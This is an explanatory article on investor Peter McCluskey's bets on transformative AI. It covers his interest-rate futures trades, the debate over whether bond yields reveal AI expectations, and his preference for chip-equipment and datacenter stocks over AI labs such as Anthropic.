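# Peter McCluskey on Investing in a World Transformed by AI

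## Who Peter McCluskey is and why he thinks markets were slow to notice AI

Peter McCluskey is a stock market speculator who has written about investing and many other topics on Bayesian Investor Blog since at least early 2005. In December 2022 he began to argue that financial markets had barely reacted to the prospect of advanced AI. His views since then are easier to check than most opinions about AI and the economy, because he gives dates for many of his forecasts and publishes many of the trades he makes on them. In *AI-Oriented Investments* (2025), for example, he lists what he owns and what he has bet against.

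### From company reports to AI

McCluskey describes himself as a speculator with a long involvement in transhumanism, the movement that hopes to extend human life and abilities through technology. His blog includes posts about stocks, book reviews, notes on diet and ageing, and experiments with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. He was writing about AI risk there by 2006. In *New blog* (December 2006), he told readers that he had also started posting on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human reasoning from which the forum LessWrong later grew. He has since taken part in a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

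For most of his career, McCluskey looked for neglected firms by reading company reports, and made little use of technology forecasts. By his own estimate, he read more reports than nearly all other investors. *Avoid News, Part 2* (2021) gives two examples. In mid-2001 he heard a glowing account of the management of Enron, the energy company that collapsed later that year. He looked up its earnings growth and return on equity, found nothing to distinguish it from a boring company, and held off. In the spring of 2020 he read enough corporate announcements to conclude that the pandemic was hurting business less than commentators believed. He made "lots of money" in the second half of that year because most investors were too pessimistic about vaccines.

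These are his own accounts, but he reports failures too. *Retrospective on my Investing Advice* (2025) reviews the guidance he gave casual investors ten years earlier, which he says worked so poorly that he was too discouraged to quantify the results. He also has unpleasant memories of the 1984 bubble in technology stocks, when he was slow to admit that doing well in a rising market did not mean he could handle every kind of market. McCluskey claims that the market is wrong about AI, but he wrote in a forum comment that he still feels an urge to tell the market it is wrong, and that he thinks such urges lead to "destructive delusions".

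### How a price reflects an expectation

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on what buyers think those profits will be. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if AI fizzles and $300 if it succeeds. If investors as a group give success a 10% chance, the share should trade at about $120, ignoring the cost of waiting and any premium for risk. If they later raise that chance to 50%, it should trade at about $200, even though the company has not yet earned any more. Someone who believed in the 50% from the start could buy at $120, wait for other investors to change their minds, and sell at about $200, possibly well before AI succeeds or fails.

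The efficient market hypothesis holds that such opportunities hardly exist, because prices already reflect available information and so nobody can reliably profit from what is publicly known. If it is right, by the time a blogger reads about AI progress, thousands of professionals have also read about it and traded until the price was fair.

Interest rates matter here because money due later is worth less than money today. The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. A bond paying 5% when people expect 3% inflation has a real rate of 2%. At that rate, $100 of today's purchasing power due in ten years is worth about $82 now. At a real rate of 5%, it is worth about $61. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that real rates therefore affect the price of every asset. AI could raise a share price by increasing expected profits, but it could also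 lower the price by raising the rate at which investors discount those profits.

The same three writers took up the question in a January 2023 post, *AGI and the EMH*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI of roughly human ability across most tasks; EMH is the efficient market hypothesis.) They argued that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years would be high if investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Those rates were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either such AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

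A few days earlier, McCluskey had argued that markets were wrong about AI. In his 2025 retrospective, he concedes that markets have grown more efficient over time, and he expects them to keep getting better at digesting standard news such as earnings reports. He used to do that work for a living, but for the past decade he has been shifting towards studying industries and the technologies behind them. He thinks markets "have not yet figured out how to react to something as unusual as ...". He suggests that one reason for the slowness is that money managers would like to believe AI will fizzle before it can replace them.

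### The claim of December 2022

McCluskey set out his position in the post *Investing for a World Transformed by AI* (2022), published a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He forecast that AI would probably cause major changes to society within a decade, and wrote that financial markets had mostly not reacted to this. He expected a large reaction to take at least a few months and perhaps years. He wrote that he would much rather buy too early than too late, so he was rearranging his investments that winter.

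In 2007, McCluskey explained in a comment why he was not trading on the possibility of an apocalypse in the 2020s. He thought it unlikely that any news in the next few years would make the trade less profitable if he waited. By the end of 2022, he expected such news and thought late buyers would pay higher prices. He still held back on some semiconductor purchases because he thought the industry was at a poor point in its cycle.

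McCluskey's 2022 post considers only scenarios in which AI reaches roughly human level sometime around 2030 to 2035 and has effects at most ten times as dramatic as those of the industrial revolution. He was not confident that such scenarios were realistic, but he thought they were plausible enough to affect how he invested. An unlikely event can still matter to an investor if its effects would be very large, a lesson McCluskey had learned from pandemics. Before 2020 he gave them little study, partly because he had once made a small profit betting that bird flu was less likely than people thought. He later called this neglect one of his bigger mistakes of 2020.

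There is a practical reason to limit how extreme the scenarios are. *Investing for the Singularity* (2024), a post on the blog Educating Silicon, argues that investment performance is irrelevant if AI causes human extinction. It is also irrelevant if a benevolent AI shares its surplus with all of humanity, because people would be rich whatever they had owned. A portfolio can only prepare for the scenarios in between, in which people survive, property rights hold and some end up with more than others. So buying AI stocks does not commit McCluskey to optimism about AI, and in the same 2022 post he wrote that it was already coming fast enough to worry him.

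A reply to Chow and colleagues, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, turns this into an objection to trying to get rich on such a forecast. It argues that a bet on AI arriving soon ties up capital until the money is of little use, because its owner is either dead or so rich that it hardly matters. Someone who expects this should spend more now instead of betting. The objection is strong against an investor who must hold until AI arrives. It is much weaker against McCluskey's approach, which depends on other investors changing their minds years earlier, so that he can sell to them and spend the proceeds while the world is still fairly normal.

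McCluskey expects AI to end his own ability to beat the market. In 2022 he guessed that in about five years several AIs would be able, given enough capital, to make stock markets too efficient for him to beat measurably. But he expected many funds to be slow to adopt them, so he thought he was unlikely to retire before 2030.

### The argument of "Peak Human Capital"

McCluskey needed a view of what investors would come to believe if they changed their minds. He gave his fullest version in *Peak Human Capital* (September 2024), warning that most of its claims were low-confidence forecasts. Human capital is the economic value of people's skills and knowledge, as distinct from physical capital such as factories, chips and power plants.

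McCluskey's argument begins with the past two centuries, when machines took over much of the work of making food, clothing and, later, computers. These goods became far cheaper than anyone before the industrial revolution could have imagined. Nobody automated the production of human minds in the same way, so minds stayed scarce, and skill and knowledge rose in value relative to other assets. McCluskey cites an estimate by the consulting firm Korn Ferry that the world's human capital was worth 2.33 times its physical capital in 2016, though he says he does not take the specific numbers very seriously.

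In McCluskey's view, AI ends the shortage of minds. His 2022 post had already given psychotherapy as an example. Most patients cannot find a first-rate therapist, because each of these therapists can treat only a tiny fraction of the people who need help. An AI that had treated a few million patients could sort them into thousands of categories and remember which approach worked best in each. McCluskey saw no good way for an investor to exploit this particular change.

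McCluskey expects AI to mostly assist workers and make them more productive for about five years from 2024. Sometime in the 2030s, he expects it to increasingly replace them and employment to fall significantly. His analysis covers the period around 2030 or 2035 when he expects AI to be better than humans at most tasks but still worse at a moderate fraction.

The constraint on growth then changes. A second excavator is of little use to a firm with one driver, but if AI can drive, the firm's output depends on how many excavators it can get. McCluskey reasons that growth across the whole economy would speed up until it ran into the next constraint, which for a significant time would probably be physical capital. He wonders whether this means growth of 10% a year or 100% a year, and says he has only a crude range of guesses. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10% and in one year at 100%.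 Because an extra machine would earn more than before, he expects interest rates to rise by at least as much as growth does, and industries that own a lot of equipment to get a larger share of profits.

He cites the stock market as evidence that human capital had been gaining. A company's book value is its recorded assets minus its debts. Those assets are mostly things like buildings, machinery and cash, and don't include what the staff know. Half a century ago the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, commonly traded at less than twice book value. In 2024 it traded at close to five times book value.

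McCluskey says that this measure is not ideal. Drug patents also lift prices above book value, as do network effects (a service becoming more useful as more people join it), proprietary data and other sources of monopoly power. He also notes that real interest rates had been unusually low for a couple of decades. Low rates raise the price of future profits, whether or not those profits come from skilled staff. The rise from 2 to 5 is consistent with his explanation and several others, and it cannot show how much of the gap AI would close.

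A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Peak Human Capital* raised a different problem. The commenter accepts that manufacturers would enjoy a windfall while physical capital was scarce, but guesses that it would last no more than a couple of years. After that, machines that build machines would make capital so abundant that prices and the manufacturers' revenue would collapse. McCluskey partly concedes the point, since he says in the essay that his analysis may apply only to a brief period before AI becomes superintelligent. The disagreement is about how long it takes to build enough factories, chips and power plants. It matters to investors because a share price that assumes decades of high profits is far too high if the profits last two years.

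### Why cautious institutions buy late

In June 2025, McCluskey considered when other investors would come to share his view of AI in *Waking up to AGI* (2025). The essay begins with politics. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book's backers had approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. On June 25, some members of Congress had talked openly about AI taking over the world, not just about lost jobs or a race with China. McCluskey thought the book's title overconfident, but he took the reception as a sign that people in power could now discuss the subject without embarrassment. He had just given $30,000 to the Center for AI Policy,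 a group that advised congressional aides.

McCluskey thought investor opinion had begun to move before political opinion but was moving more gradually, and he expected the two to meet. Institutional investors, such as pension funds, tend to be somewhat averse to risk, and he predicted that some would shift towards AI stocks once they could point to clear evidence that transformative AI was no longer a fringe belief. A fund manager who loses money on an idea that colleagues regard as science fiction has a hard time defending the decision. Waiting until a former central banker takes the idea seriously may cost the fund some return, but it makes the decision easier to defend and so protects the manager's job. Individual speculators can buy earlier because they don't have to justify their decisions to anyone.

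This is thin evidence about markets. Endorsements and a congressional hearing show what some prominent people were willing to say, but the post contains no figures on what institutions owned. McCluskey admitted he did not know how much the change in political talk would influence markets. The awakening could also hurt the stocks he hoped it would lift, because politicians who take AI seriously may decide to restrict it. In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause?* (2026), he still expected AI's power to surprise both markets and voters, mainly in 2027.

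McCluskey's critics and rivals disagree with him on three questions. The first is whether interest rates reveal what investors expect from AI, and McCluskey has placed his own bets on this. The second is which companies will keep the profits, since he favours hardware makers over the labs that train the models. The third is whether AI stocks have become a bubble that a government-imposed pause could burst. He started selling some of his holdings in 2026 because of that danger.

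## Whether interest rates show what markets expect from AI

McCluskey expects AI to raise interest rates by making capital more productive. Suppose a warehouse owner can buy a robot for $100,000 and earn $5,000 a year from it after running costs and wear. She will borrow the money at 4% but not at 6%. If better AI lets the same robot earn $15,000 a year, she will borrow at any rate up to 15%, and so will her competitors. They compete for a limited pool of savings, which bids rates up. This is why he expects rates to rise by at least as much as growth does. On Bayesian Investor Blog in 2024, he guessed that AI would raise rates further by ending a shortage of skilled people, which had left few useful ways to invest and so helped keep real rates low.

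In May 2026 he predicted on Bayesian Investor Blog that interest rates would be roughly 11% in 2029 without any AI regulation, and roughly 7% if governments impose a pause. He did not specify in the post whether these rates include inflation. In a forum comment he wrote that growth above 10% a year now "looks close to inevitable". He expected growth comfortably above 5% even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at its 2027 level, because firms would keep adapting AI to robotics and other uses. This helps explain why he expects high rates even with a pause.

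### His bets on futures

McCluskey has bet on this view with SOFR futures. SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, is what financial firms pay to borrow dollars overnight against US Treasury securities. A three-month SOFR contract settles at 100 minus the average rate over a specified three-month period. If traders expect 3.5%, the contract trades at 96.5. If the rate then averages 7%, someone who sold at that price gains 3.5 points, or $8,750 per contract.

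He began with Eurodollar futures, which were similar contracts on another dollar rate. The exchange converted them to SOFR contracts in April 2023. He sold contracts for distant years and bought contracts for 2025, because he expected inflation to cool before AI pushed rates up. He spent nearly two months trying to sell the December 2032 contract, slowly lowering his price, before deciding that nobody was paying attention to it. He traded the September 2029 contract instead.

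In a comment posted by early February 2026, McCluskey wrote that a year earlier he had mainly been betting on higher rates around 2030, because he expected rates to fall in 2025 and 2026. He now guessed that the choice of maturity made little difference, though he had not thought much about it.

McCluskey had also come to avoid bonds for reasons other than productive capital. He thought job losses from AI might make the Federal Reserve less worried about inflation, and might cut tax revenue so that the government had to sell more bonds. He also thought President Trump was pressing the Fed towards inflationary policies. Another commenter objected that job losses would give the Fed a reason to cut rates, and that pressure from Trump would tend to lower short-term rates while raising long-term ones. The objection is a problem for a bet on SOFR, which closely follows the Fed's policy rate. The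 bet's result would also be hard to interpret, because SOFR is not adjusted for inflation. McCluskey could win because prices were rising fast, even if he was wrong about capital.

### The argument from saving

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reached a similar forecast by thinking about savers. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have no reason at all. Either way lenders become scarce, and borrowers must offer more to attract them. The argument fits in one line:

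r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer having things now to having them later, δ is the yearly risk that everyone dies, and g is the growth of consumption. Chow and colleagues include the risk of death in ρ. γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When γ is 1, a person who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from one more dollar.

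If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, the real rate is 3% when growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction. Raising growth to 10% raises the rate to 11%. Keeping growth at 2% but adding a 5% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 8%. An observer therefore can't tell from a high rate whether investors expect abundance or catastrophe, but a low rate is supposed to mean they expect neither.

In a standard growth model, McCluskey's borrowers and these savers face the same interest rate, so the two explanations are compatible. They differ on whether rates should rise with the risk of extinction. McCluskey's mechanism gives no reason for them to, since the chance that the world may end does not make a warehouse owner willing to pay more for a loan.

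In their January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues put published AI forecasts into a version of the formula that allows for uncertainty. They used the researcher Ajeya Cotra's yearly probabilities of transformative AI, which start at 2% and rise to 4%. They assumed that such AI had a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. This gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. A 50% chance of such AI by 2032, roughly when McCluskey expected major changes, would have added 6.5 percentage points.

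The actual US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, below even the no-AI figure, so the model gets the level wrong. Chow and colleagues put more weight on the gap between the scenarios, and concluded that investors saw very little chance of transformative AI within ten years.

If investors were wrong, a lot of money was at stake. A bond that pays $1,000 in 30 years and nothing before then is worth about $552 at a yield of 2%. At 5% it is worth about $231, a loss of 58%. Chow and colleagues estimated that a rise of three percentage points in long-term rates would reduce the value of US Treasury bonds alone by about $1 trillion, and they doubted that professional investors would miss a chance to make so much money.

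The formula needs evidence that expected growth affects rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are close to real rates, and forecasters' surveys from 89 countries. They found higher real rates where and when people expected faster growth. They had only 20 to 30 years of data from most of the bond markets, and growth and rates both drifted down for much of that time, so the sample contains fewer independent observations than it seems to. It also doesn't include any growth close to 30%.

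### Whether anyone would correct the price

The critic who objected that a bet on AI pays off only once money has stopped mattering also argued that investors who spend more instead of betting will not move interest rates. Even very rich investors cannot spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings, and the critic estimated that tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved. On this view, long-term rates reflect the expectations of upper-middle-class savers more than those of the best-informed investors.

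Chow and colleagues answered that this objection would apply to every trade against a wrong price, because all such trades depend on other people changing their minds. They had also conceded that the bet fails if AI takes over so suddenly that the price never has time to correct. McCluskey's bet has the same weakness, because it depends on a few years in which money still buys things and fails if the change takes weeks.

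A related reply is that hardly anyone in the bond market is thinking about AI. The sums traded on interest rates are so large that the few people with a view on transformative AI cannot move the price, and most of them prefer AI stocks, where they expect better returns. McCluskey saw few other traders in the December 2032 contract over two months, which is a small piece of evidence for this. Such inattention would make low rates less useful as a forecast, but it would strengthen his case that the price is wrong. Normally it would also mean a long wait for the price to correct. A SOFR contract partly avoids the wait because it settles on the rate borrowers pay, so a seller who holds it to the end can profit even if no trader changes their mind. The seller still has to find cash to cover losses if rates fall first.

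### How a boom could leave safe rates low

McCluskey's warehouse owner takes a risk when she buys a robot, while lending to the US government carries very little risk. The return on the robot is the safe interest rate plus a premium for bearing risk. AI could make robots far more profitable but raise only the premium, not the safe rate.

The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract quoted in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The equity premium, which is the extra return investors demand for holding stocks, rises from 6% to over 20%. If the gains from growth go to people who already own risky assets, people who mainly hold safe bonds may expect their wages to lose value and may save more, which would push the safe rate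 down.

This is a more serious threat to McCluskey's bet than the worry about money becoming useless. Even if his reasoning about productive capital is correct, SOFR could stay low because it is close to a safe rate, while his stocks might do very well.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, reach an intermediate conclusion. They use companies' investment in AI to infer the growth that would justify it. The long-term growth they infer averages about 7% a year, with substantial risk, but the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three points. Fear of a bad outcome makes people save more, which offsets much of the effect of expected riches on the safe rate. By contrast, the 2026 version of the paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish finds a large effect on interest rates and an ambiguous one on the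 equity premium, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*.

The formula can account for uncertainty by subtracting a term, which is half the variance of growth when γ is 1. If growth averages 10% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the real rate drops from 11% to 9%. Uncertainty of that size reduces the effect but doesn't reverse it, and Maresca's result requires unequal gains as well.

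Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An extra dollar soon loses its value to people if AI mostly gives them more of what they already have, but they have a reason to keep saving if it invents things they badly want and cannot yet buy. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could in principle break the link between growth and interest rates, though the link between extinction risk and rates would remain.

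Another argument, which applies only to government debt, is that faster growth would bring in more tax, improve the public finances and make Treasury bonds safer, so their yields could fall even if other rates did not. This would hurt someone who had bet against long-term Treasuries. It matters much less for SOFR futures, because the risk of an overnight loan depends little on the government's finances in 2050. The argument contradicts McCluskey's expectation that job losses will shrink tax revenue and force the government to borrow more.

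### What bond yields did when new models came out

If investors learn something about AI when a lab releases a new model, bond yields should move around that date. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this. Its July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. McCluskey's mechanism and the saving argument both imply that yields should rise on news of faster progress.

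Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the decline.

With only 30 events, the movements in yields could be due to chance. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and measured how often yields moved as much around those dates. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, they estimated a probability of about 4% that chance would produce so large a move in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. With 30 days on either side, the probability was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

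They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for when general AI would arrive moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17. A change that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time with the shorter window and 4% of the time with the longer one. Yields showed no clear change around the other 13. Dropping any one release left the results similar, but dropping certain sets of two or three made them statistically insignificant.

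So bond investors do seem to react to AI, which counts against the claim that nobody in this market is thinking about it. Their beliefs are harder to work out. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world without scarcity) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points less growth or a fall of nearly 3 points in the yearly probability. It seems unlikely that rapid AI progress made investors so much gloomier about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

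Maresca's account of unequal gains is one possible explanation. Another is that AI makes rich people richer, and they save much of the gain, which pushes rates down. Andrews and Farboodi partly checked the argument about public finances. If Treasuries were becoming safer, the cost of insuring against a US government default should have changed around the releases, but they found no strong pattern.

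None of this refutes McCluskey's forecast for 2029. A model release can lower yields for weeks, and a shortage of chips, power plants and robots could still raise them years later. But if each impressive new model were bringing other investors round to his view of interest rates, yields should rise after releases, and they have fallen instead.

### Why real rates have risen anyway

Real rates are higher than they were in 2020, but the timing mostly does not fit AI as the cause. The US 30-year real rate rose from −0.4% to 1.6% during 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until November 30 of that year. Chow and colleagues thought high inflation, the war in Ukraine and the Fed's tightening were much more plausible causes than a change in expectations about AI.

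Inflation-protected bonds help separate some of these causes. An oil shock that makes people expect higher prices raises the yield on an ordinary bond, but it should have much less effect on a bond whose payments rise with prices. The shock can still raise real yields for a while if the Fed responds by tightening.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tried to remove such temporary influences by studying the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once passing disturbances had faded. The four estimates they used, all drawn from bond prices, rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from their lows in 2020 and 2021 to September 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes that fell within three-day windows around particular kinds of news.

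| News | Change in the natural rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 52 events affecting the federal budget | +0.23 |
| 26 AI model releases | −0.28 |
| Fed policy meetings | −0.23 |
| All days, with or without such news | +1.16 |

News about government borrowing thus accounts for about a fifth of the rise, which is probably an overestimate because it counts a broad range of budget events. AI news was associated with a fall, as Andrews and Farboodi also found, but the two studies use mostly the same releases, so neither independently confirms the other. Three-day windows will also miss what investors learn gradually from earnings calls or using the models at work. Most of the increase remains unexplained. Natural rates seem to have risen in many countries, so Christensen and Rudebusch suspect global causes such as geopolitical tension and less open capital markets.

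Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026) discusses why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Fed officials disagree about whether they should. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to increase demand for capital and reduce saving, and he has modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate. Fed chair Kevin Warsh calls AI "structurally disinflationary", which Christensen and Rudebusch take to imply lower real rates. McCluskey's futures depend on whether Barr or Warsh sets policy around 2030, because if the Fed holds overnight rates down while AI makes capital scarce, inflation may rise first and SOFR only later.

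## Which companies he expects to profit, and how his choices have done

McCluskey expects machines to become the scarce part of the economy, so profits should go to companies that make or own them. He ranks makers of chips and chipmaking equipment near the top, along with companies that build datacenters or supply electricity. He expects less from AI labs and little from ordinary software companies.

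The ranking depends on how hard each product is to copy. Building a rival chip factory takes years and billions of dollars, while writing a rival program takes programmers, whose work AI is making cheap. In *Peak Human Capital* on Bayesian Investor Blog, McCluskey named Oracle, Intuit and Adobe as companies that profit because their software is hard to replicate and customers can't easily check that a replica works. He argued that AI makes both the replicating and the checking easier. He made an exception for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, because a rival with equally good software would still have to spend heavily to convince passengers and regulators that it was safe.

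### What he bought in 2022

Most of the holdings McCluskey listed on Bayesian Investor Blog in December 2022 were in companies that supply the AI industry. He preferred makers of chipmaking equipment, such as ASML and KLA, to companies more directly involved in making chips. One reason was that demand for the equipment depends less on any particular use. If Google's chips displace Nvidia's, whoever manufactures Google's chips still needs that equipment.

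His other reason was that equipment sales are more cyclical. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 machines and replaces ten a year. If it expands by 10% one year, it buys 20 machines, and its supplier's sales double. Sales fall just as sharply when the chipmaker stops expanding, which is why he was putting off some stock purchases.

He expected AI to increase demand for electricity, and he expected solar farms to meet an important part of that demand. His largest solar bets were Canadian Solar and SCI Engineered Materials, and he also owned four companies that work on power grids or solar construction. He was wary of electric utilities because regulators keep utility shareholders' returns mostly unrelated to demand. In robotics he had tiny positions in Symbotic and three makers of lidar, the laser sensors that some driverless vehicles use. He suspected that the main winners in robotics were not yet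 on the stock market.

He saw no great investments among datacenter companies. He thought Equinix, for example, would probably grow faster, but would have to sell so many new shares to pay for its buildings that its revenue per share would not grow impressively. This is a problem for his whole ranking, because an industry can take a growing share of the economy's profits while its existing shareholders gain little, if its companies keep issuing shares to buy equipment. By 2024, however, his examples of likely winners included the datacenter company Applied Digital.

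McCluskey also wanted some exposure to the AI labs. He owned a modest amount of Google stock because he thought its DeepMind lab was slightly more likely than any other company to produce valuable AI. He had offered to invest $100,000 in Conjecture, an AI startup, but it did not seem interested in such a small amount. He thought there was a 50% chance that at least one new startup would make both DeepMind and OpenAI irrelevant. Anthropic was on his list of startups to watch, but he had little hope of investing in a diversified set of them.

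### The dispute over the labs' profits

By September 2024, McCluskey had a stronger reason to avoid the labs. He thought the previous year had shown that they had little "secret sauce", and that better models came mainly from more computing power and many small improvements that competitors could mostly copy. He expected the leaders to stay a few months ahead, because they would be the first to use the newest AI to develop the next one. A hedge fund might pay a large premium for that lead because it has to outthink other funds, but someone who wants help with an email would not.

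He thought profits for software-only companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could still exceed $100 billion. But some people were predicting that investors would put trillions of dollars into the labs. If they put in $2 trillion and the labs earned $100 billion a year, the return would be 5%. He therefore expected the median return to be mediocre, unless the labs also became hardware companies by learning to build or run datacenters.

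McCluskey thought a lab might instead gain enough monopoly power to control a large fraction of the world's wealth, and that a 10% chance of this was a plausible reason to buy shares in one. For example, if a share has a 10% chance of rising to fifty times its price and otherwise becomes worthless, the buyer will probably lose everything, but the average payoff is five times the price. He still wasn't eager to look into rumours of ways to invest in Anthropic.

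In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, the economist Brad DeLong makes a similar case against the labs. He argues that a rival can train a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one, and that freely available models push prices down further. He calls the result the "Airline Scenario", because airlines are very useful to their passengers but earn almost nothing for their owners. Joshi (2026), in *AI is becoming a financial engineering business*, argues that once models are commodities, the advantage goes to the company with the strongest balance sheet.

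The comparison with airlines is awkward for McCluskey too, since airlines own a lot of expensive equipment. Owning machines is profitable only while competitors cannot easily get more of them. ASML, whose most advanced machines have no close substitute, meets that condition better than a maker of solar panels does.

In *A Business Model for AI* (2025), McCluskey became more hopeful about the labs. He still expected competition to push chatbot prices down to roughly the cost of computing, but he predicted that the labs would keep their best models to themselves and use them to staff startups that the labs owned. He guessed that between 2028 and 2033 a leading lab could produce one to ten successful startups a year, each worth between $1 billion and $100 billion. A lab that had invested $1 trillion in datacenters would then earn a return of between 0.1% and about 100% a year. He called the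 datacenters "reasonable gambles" and kept putting most of his money into the companies that help build them.

A lab that follows this plan gives up the income it could earn by selling its best model to everyone else. It also risks choosing the wrong businesses in many industries, whereas a lab that sells access leaves that risk to its customers.

The opposing view is that the leading labs can make good profits just by selling AI. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) argued in July that Anthropic was already doing so, largely because software developers had taken up its coding tool, Claude Code. They put the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at an annual rate of about $100 billion. On this view, small differences in quality matter when an AI does long pieces of work, so businesses will pay well for the best model, and McCluskey's hedge fund would be a typical customer.

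### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and added its third-quarter results a week later. The first-half figures come from press reports collected in Tsai (2026), *Anthropic S-1*. The third-quarter loss comes from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
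| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising valuation. The net loss therefore doesn't settle the argument in McCluskey's favour, and the operating loss is a better guide to the business.

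Anthropic's revenue is a problem for McCluskey's view that most users will not pay much for AI. Most of its third-quarter revenue came from charges for the amount of data its models process, with a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Total revenue was about twelve times what it was a year earlier. Customers are evidently willing to spend far more on AI than the price of a chatbot subscription.

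The profits fit his view better. Over nine months Anthropic lost about $1.3 billion from operations on revenue of $33 billion. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and Brookhart and colleagues had forecast a profit of over $1 billion for the third. Instead it made a loss, which Rijo attributes to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. With the same revenue and without that bill, Anthropic would have made about $4.4 billion that quarter. The money went to the owners of computers, as McCluskey would expect when hardware is scarce.

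Losses at a company growing this fast are weak evidence that competition has destroyed its profits, since it may be spending its current revenue on developing future models. Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business is very profitable but that competition may eliminate all the profits. The dispute will be easier to judge when the labs no longer need to grow so quickly.

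Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, six months after McCluskey chose not to pursue the rumours. By May 2026 the valuation had risen nearly sixteenfold to $965 billion, according to meetpateltech's Hacker News thread *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation*. Early investors gained somewhat less than that because the company issued new shares. Avoiding the labs has therefore meant missing large gains so far, even if McCluskey turns out to be right about their profits.

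McCluskey still assigned the labs a small share of the value in a model he published on Bayesian Investor Blog in May 2026. He assumed that by the start of 2028 the frontier labs would be worth $3 trillion, semiconductor companies $8 trillion and hyperscalers $22 trillion. He counts Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle as hyperscalers, the largest owners of datacenters. Anthropic alone had already reached nearly a third of the figure for all the labs. The categories also overlap, because Alphabet owns DeepMind, and Oracle is one of the software companies he expected AI to hurt.

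Hardware makers cannot do well for long if their customers go broke. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Its suppliers will collect all of that only if Anthropic earns or raises enough to pay. In *What's the Current Stock Market Bubble?* (2025), McCluskey listed a loss of confidence in the labs' profits as one way the AI boom could fail. His strategy works best if the labs earn enough to keep buying hardware but not enough to make their own shares the better investment.

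### Nvidia and Microsoft

In 2022, McCluskey expected his readers to be surprised that he was not recommending Nvidia, whose chips train most AI models. He left it out because the stock was more expensive, relative to earnings and sales, than his other semiconductor holdings, and because he suspected that its fans underestimated the risk of competition from chips designed more specifically for AI.

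Nvidia then rose about tenfold, from $14.61 when the post appeared to a peak of $147.63 in November 2024, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post. Someone who had put 5% of their savings into it would have increased their total savings by 45% at that peak, if the rest stayed flat.

McCluskey's mistake was to compare the price with past earnings. If a share costs $60 and the company earns $1 a share, it trades at 60 times earnings. If earnings quadruple, the same price is only 15 times earnings. McCluskey usually relied on company reports, but his own forecast was for a huge change in demand for AI hardware, which he believed investors were ignoring. Past earnings are a poor guide to a company's value just before such a change.

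He may still be right about competition. In 2024 he argued that Nvidia's very high profit margins come from its software, and that rivals would use AI to replicate its results over the following decade. He expected manufacturers such as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, to get a larger share of the price of a chip. But a margin can shrink for years while total profit keeps growing, so this forecast gave little reason to avoid the stock in 2022.

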